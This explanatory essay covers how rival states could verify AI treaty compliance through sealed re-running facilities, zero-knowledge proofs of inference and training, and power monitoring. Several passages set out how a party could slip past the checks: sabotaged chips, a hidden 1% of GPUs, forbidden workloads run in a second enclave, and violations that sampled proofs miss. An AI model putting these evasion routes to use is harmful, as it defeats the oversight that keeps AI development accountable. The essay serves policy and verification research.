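Suppose two rival states agree to run only AI models that have passed tests they both accept. Each assumes that the other's government, chip makers and cloud companies are working together. Trusted hardware is then a poor way to check compliance, because a state could make its chip makers certify false keys.

Inspecting the chips wouldn't prove that they can be trusted. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only how they treated the silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only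 with extremely simple circuits.

Cankaya therefore makes re-running in a sealed facility the "tentative plan A":

1. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The inspecting state receives the hashes, and the host state keeps the data.
2. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers in the same data centre, along with the model and the conditions of the run.
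3. At least three small clusters repeat the computation. The host trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. A verdict leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. Both states see it, and it contains little more than the hashes that were checked.

Neither state has to trust the other's chips, because each can block a false verdict with its own cluster. An AI inspector in the facility could also check the text for forbidden uses of the model, such as fraud or help with biological weapons. To do the same with a proof, the host would have to produce a proof of the inspector's run as well.

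However, computers built by a rival would process the host's most valuable secrets. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the facility could matter. Guards, sensors and one-way optical links are supposed to prevent leaks, but the complete system doesn't exist yet. The paper's target is for the system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a "tentative plan B", to be used if they mature. They would replace the sealed facility. The host would prove that the approved model produced the hashed traffic, and the inspecting state could check the proof at home on its own computers. A proof is most useful in this situation because no foreign machine would process the weights.

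Computing time may be a smaller obstacle than the number of violations that a sample of proofs could miss. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's 2024 speed on a 13-billion-weight model, 100 additional GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs passed, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, little more than one H100 could make that many proofs for short requests. But that limit would still allow almost 5 million violations a day, which could be enough for a secret military or hacking project.

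The mismatch between integer and floating-point arithmetic is harder to deal with. A failed proof might lead to a refund in a commercial dispute, but under a treaty it could lead to an accusation of breaking the agreement. Cankaya argues that an agreement would collapse if the states treated every technical fault as cheating, and would deter nobody if they excused every fault. The states would need to measure how often honest checks fail and agree beforehand how to investigate failures. Plan A can repeat the original rounding exactly, but doing so efficiently inside a proof is an open problem.

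States would also have to be very sure that the proofs hide the weights. A sealed facility keeps the data in one guarded place, but a rival could store every proof it receives and spend years searching for a flaw. FlashProve's batched mode still lacks a machine-checked guarantee of secrecy. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a state might not accept.

### Finding what nobody declared

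Both plans start with hashes of traffic from known servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. A proof of inference helps only with the first task.

Small gaps in the declarations can be enough for a violation. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run an approved model in one protected environment and a forbidden program in another on the same machine. If 1% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre went unaccounted for, those 100 GPUs could perform about 10^24 operations in roughly 100 days, reaching the strict limit on training in MIRI's proposed treaty.

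Inspectors could check a data centre's declared work against its power use. The workshop's participants thought a state would find it harder to manipulate outside measurements than reports from chips inside its own data centre. Power readings are coarse, but this also means they reveal fewer secrets.

Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies to detect hidden data centres. These methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also propose technical methods, such as network taps and power sensors, but these could probably be evaded until researchers have done much more work on them.

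The same limits apply to agreements on the pace of AI development. Anthropic suggests only that proofs could be part of "a toolkit" for such agreements. Constantin links this use to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace frontier development.

### The dispute over proofs of training

Many proposed agreements would limit training rather than inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their estimate of 2% to 10% overhead with the 500,000-fold overhead that they attribute to Baker and colleagues.

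These figures measure different things. The high one describes existing methods, which prove the whole computation. The low one covers the extra work during training but leaves out the later work of proving the steps an auditor picks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that existing methods are impractical for frontier training, but they blame the conversion to integers and the attempt to prove everything, and argue that a new design could avoid both. The disagreement is therefore about whether engineers can build such a system and whether sampled steps, tied to records from the auditor's own devices, would be good enough.

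Most of the estimated 2% to 10% comes from making training exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. The estimate assumes one way of dividing a model among GPUs. With another common method, tensor parallelism, repeatable settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and the specialized software that might fix this isn't ready. The estimate is therefore probably too low for many frontier training runs.

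The case for starting now doesn't depend on that figure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype in about three years, compared with six to ten for new chips designed for verification. They also argue that the tools must exist before states begin to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has been in force since 1975 without a verification system.

### Does any law accept these proofs?

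As of late 2026, it isn't clear that any law or technical standard accepts a proof of inference as evidence of compliance. Writers on AI governance treat such proofs as a tool for the future. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* mentions the EU's AI Act as a setting where a developer might use proofs of training, but that doesn't mean the Act recognises them.

A proof of inference doesn't show how much computation went into training, so a regulator couldn't use it to check the figure a developer reports. The AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 training operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10^26 for a similar purpose until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both relied on developers to report their own figures.

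To accept proofs of inference, a regulator would need an official register of model commitments, a list of approved proof systems and verifying programs, and a minimum level of soundness. It would also have to decide how many honest replies may go unproved before the provider has to explain why.
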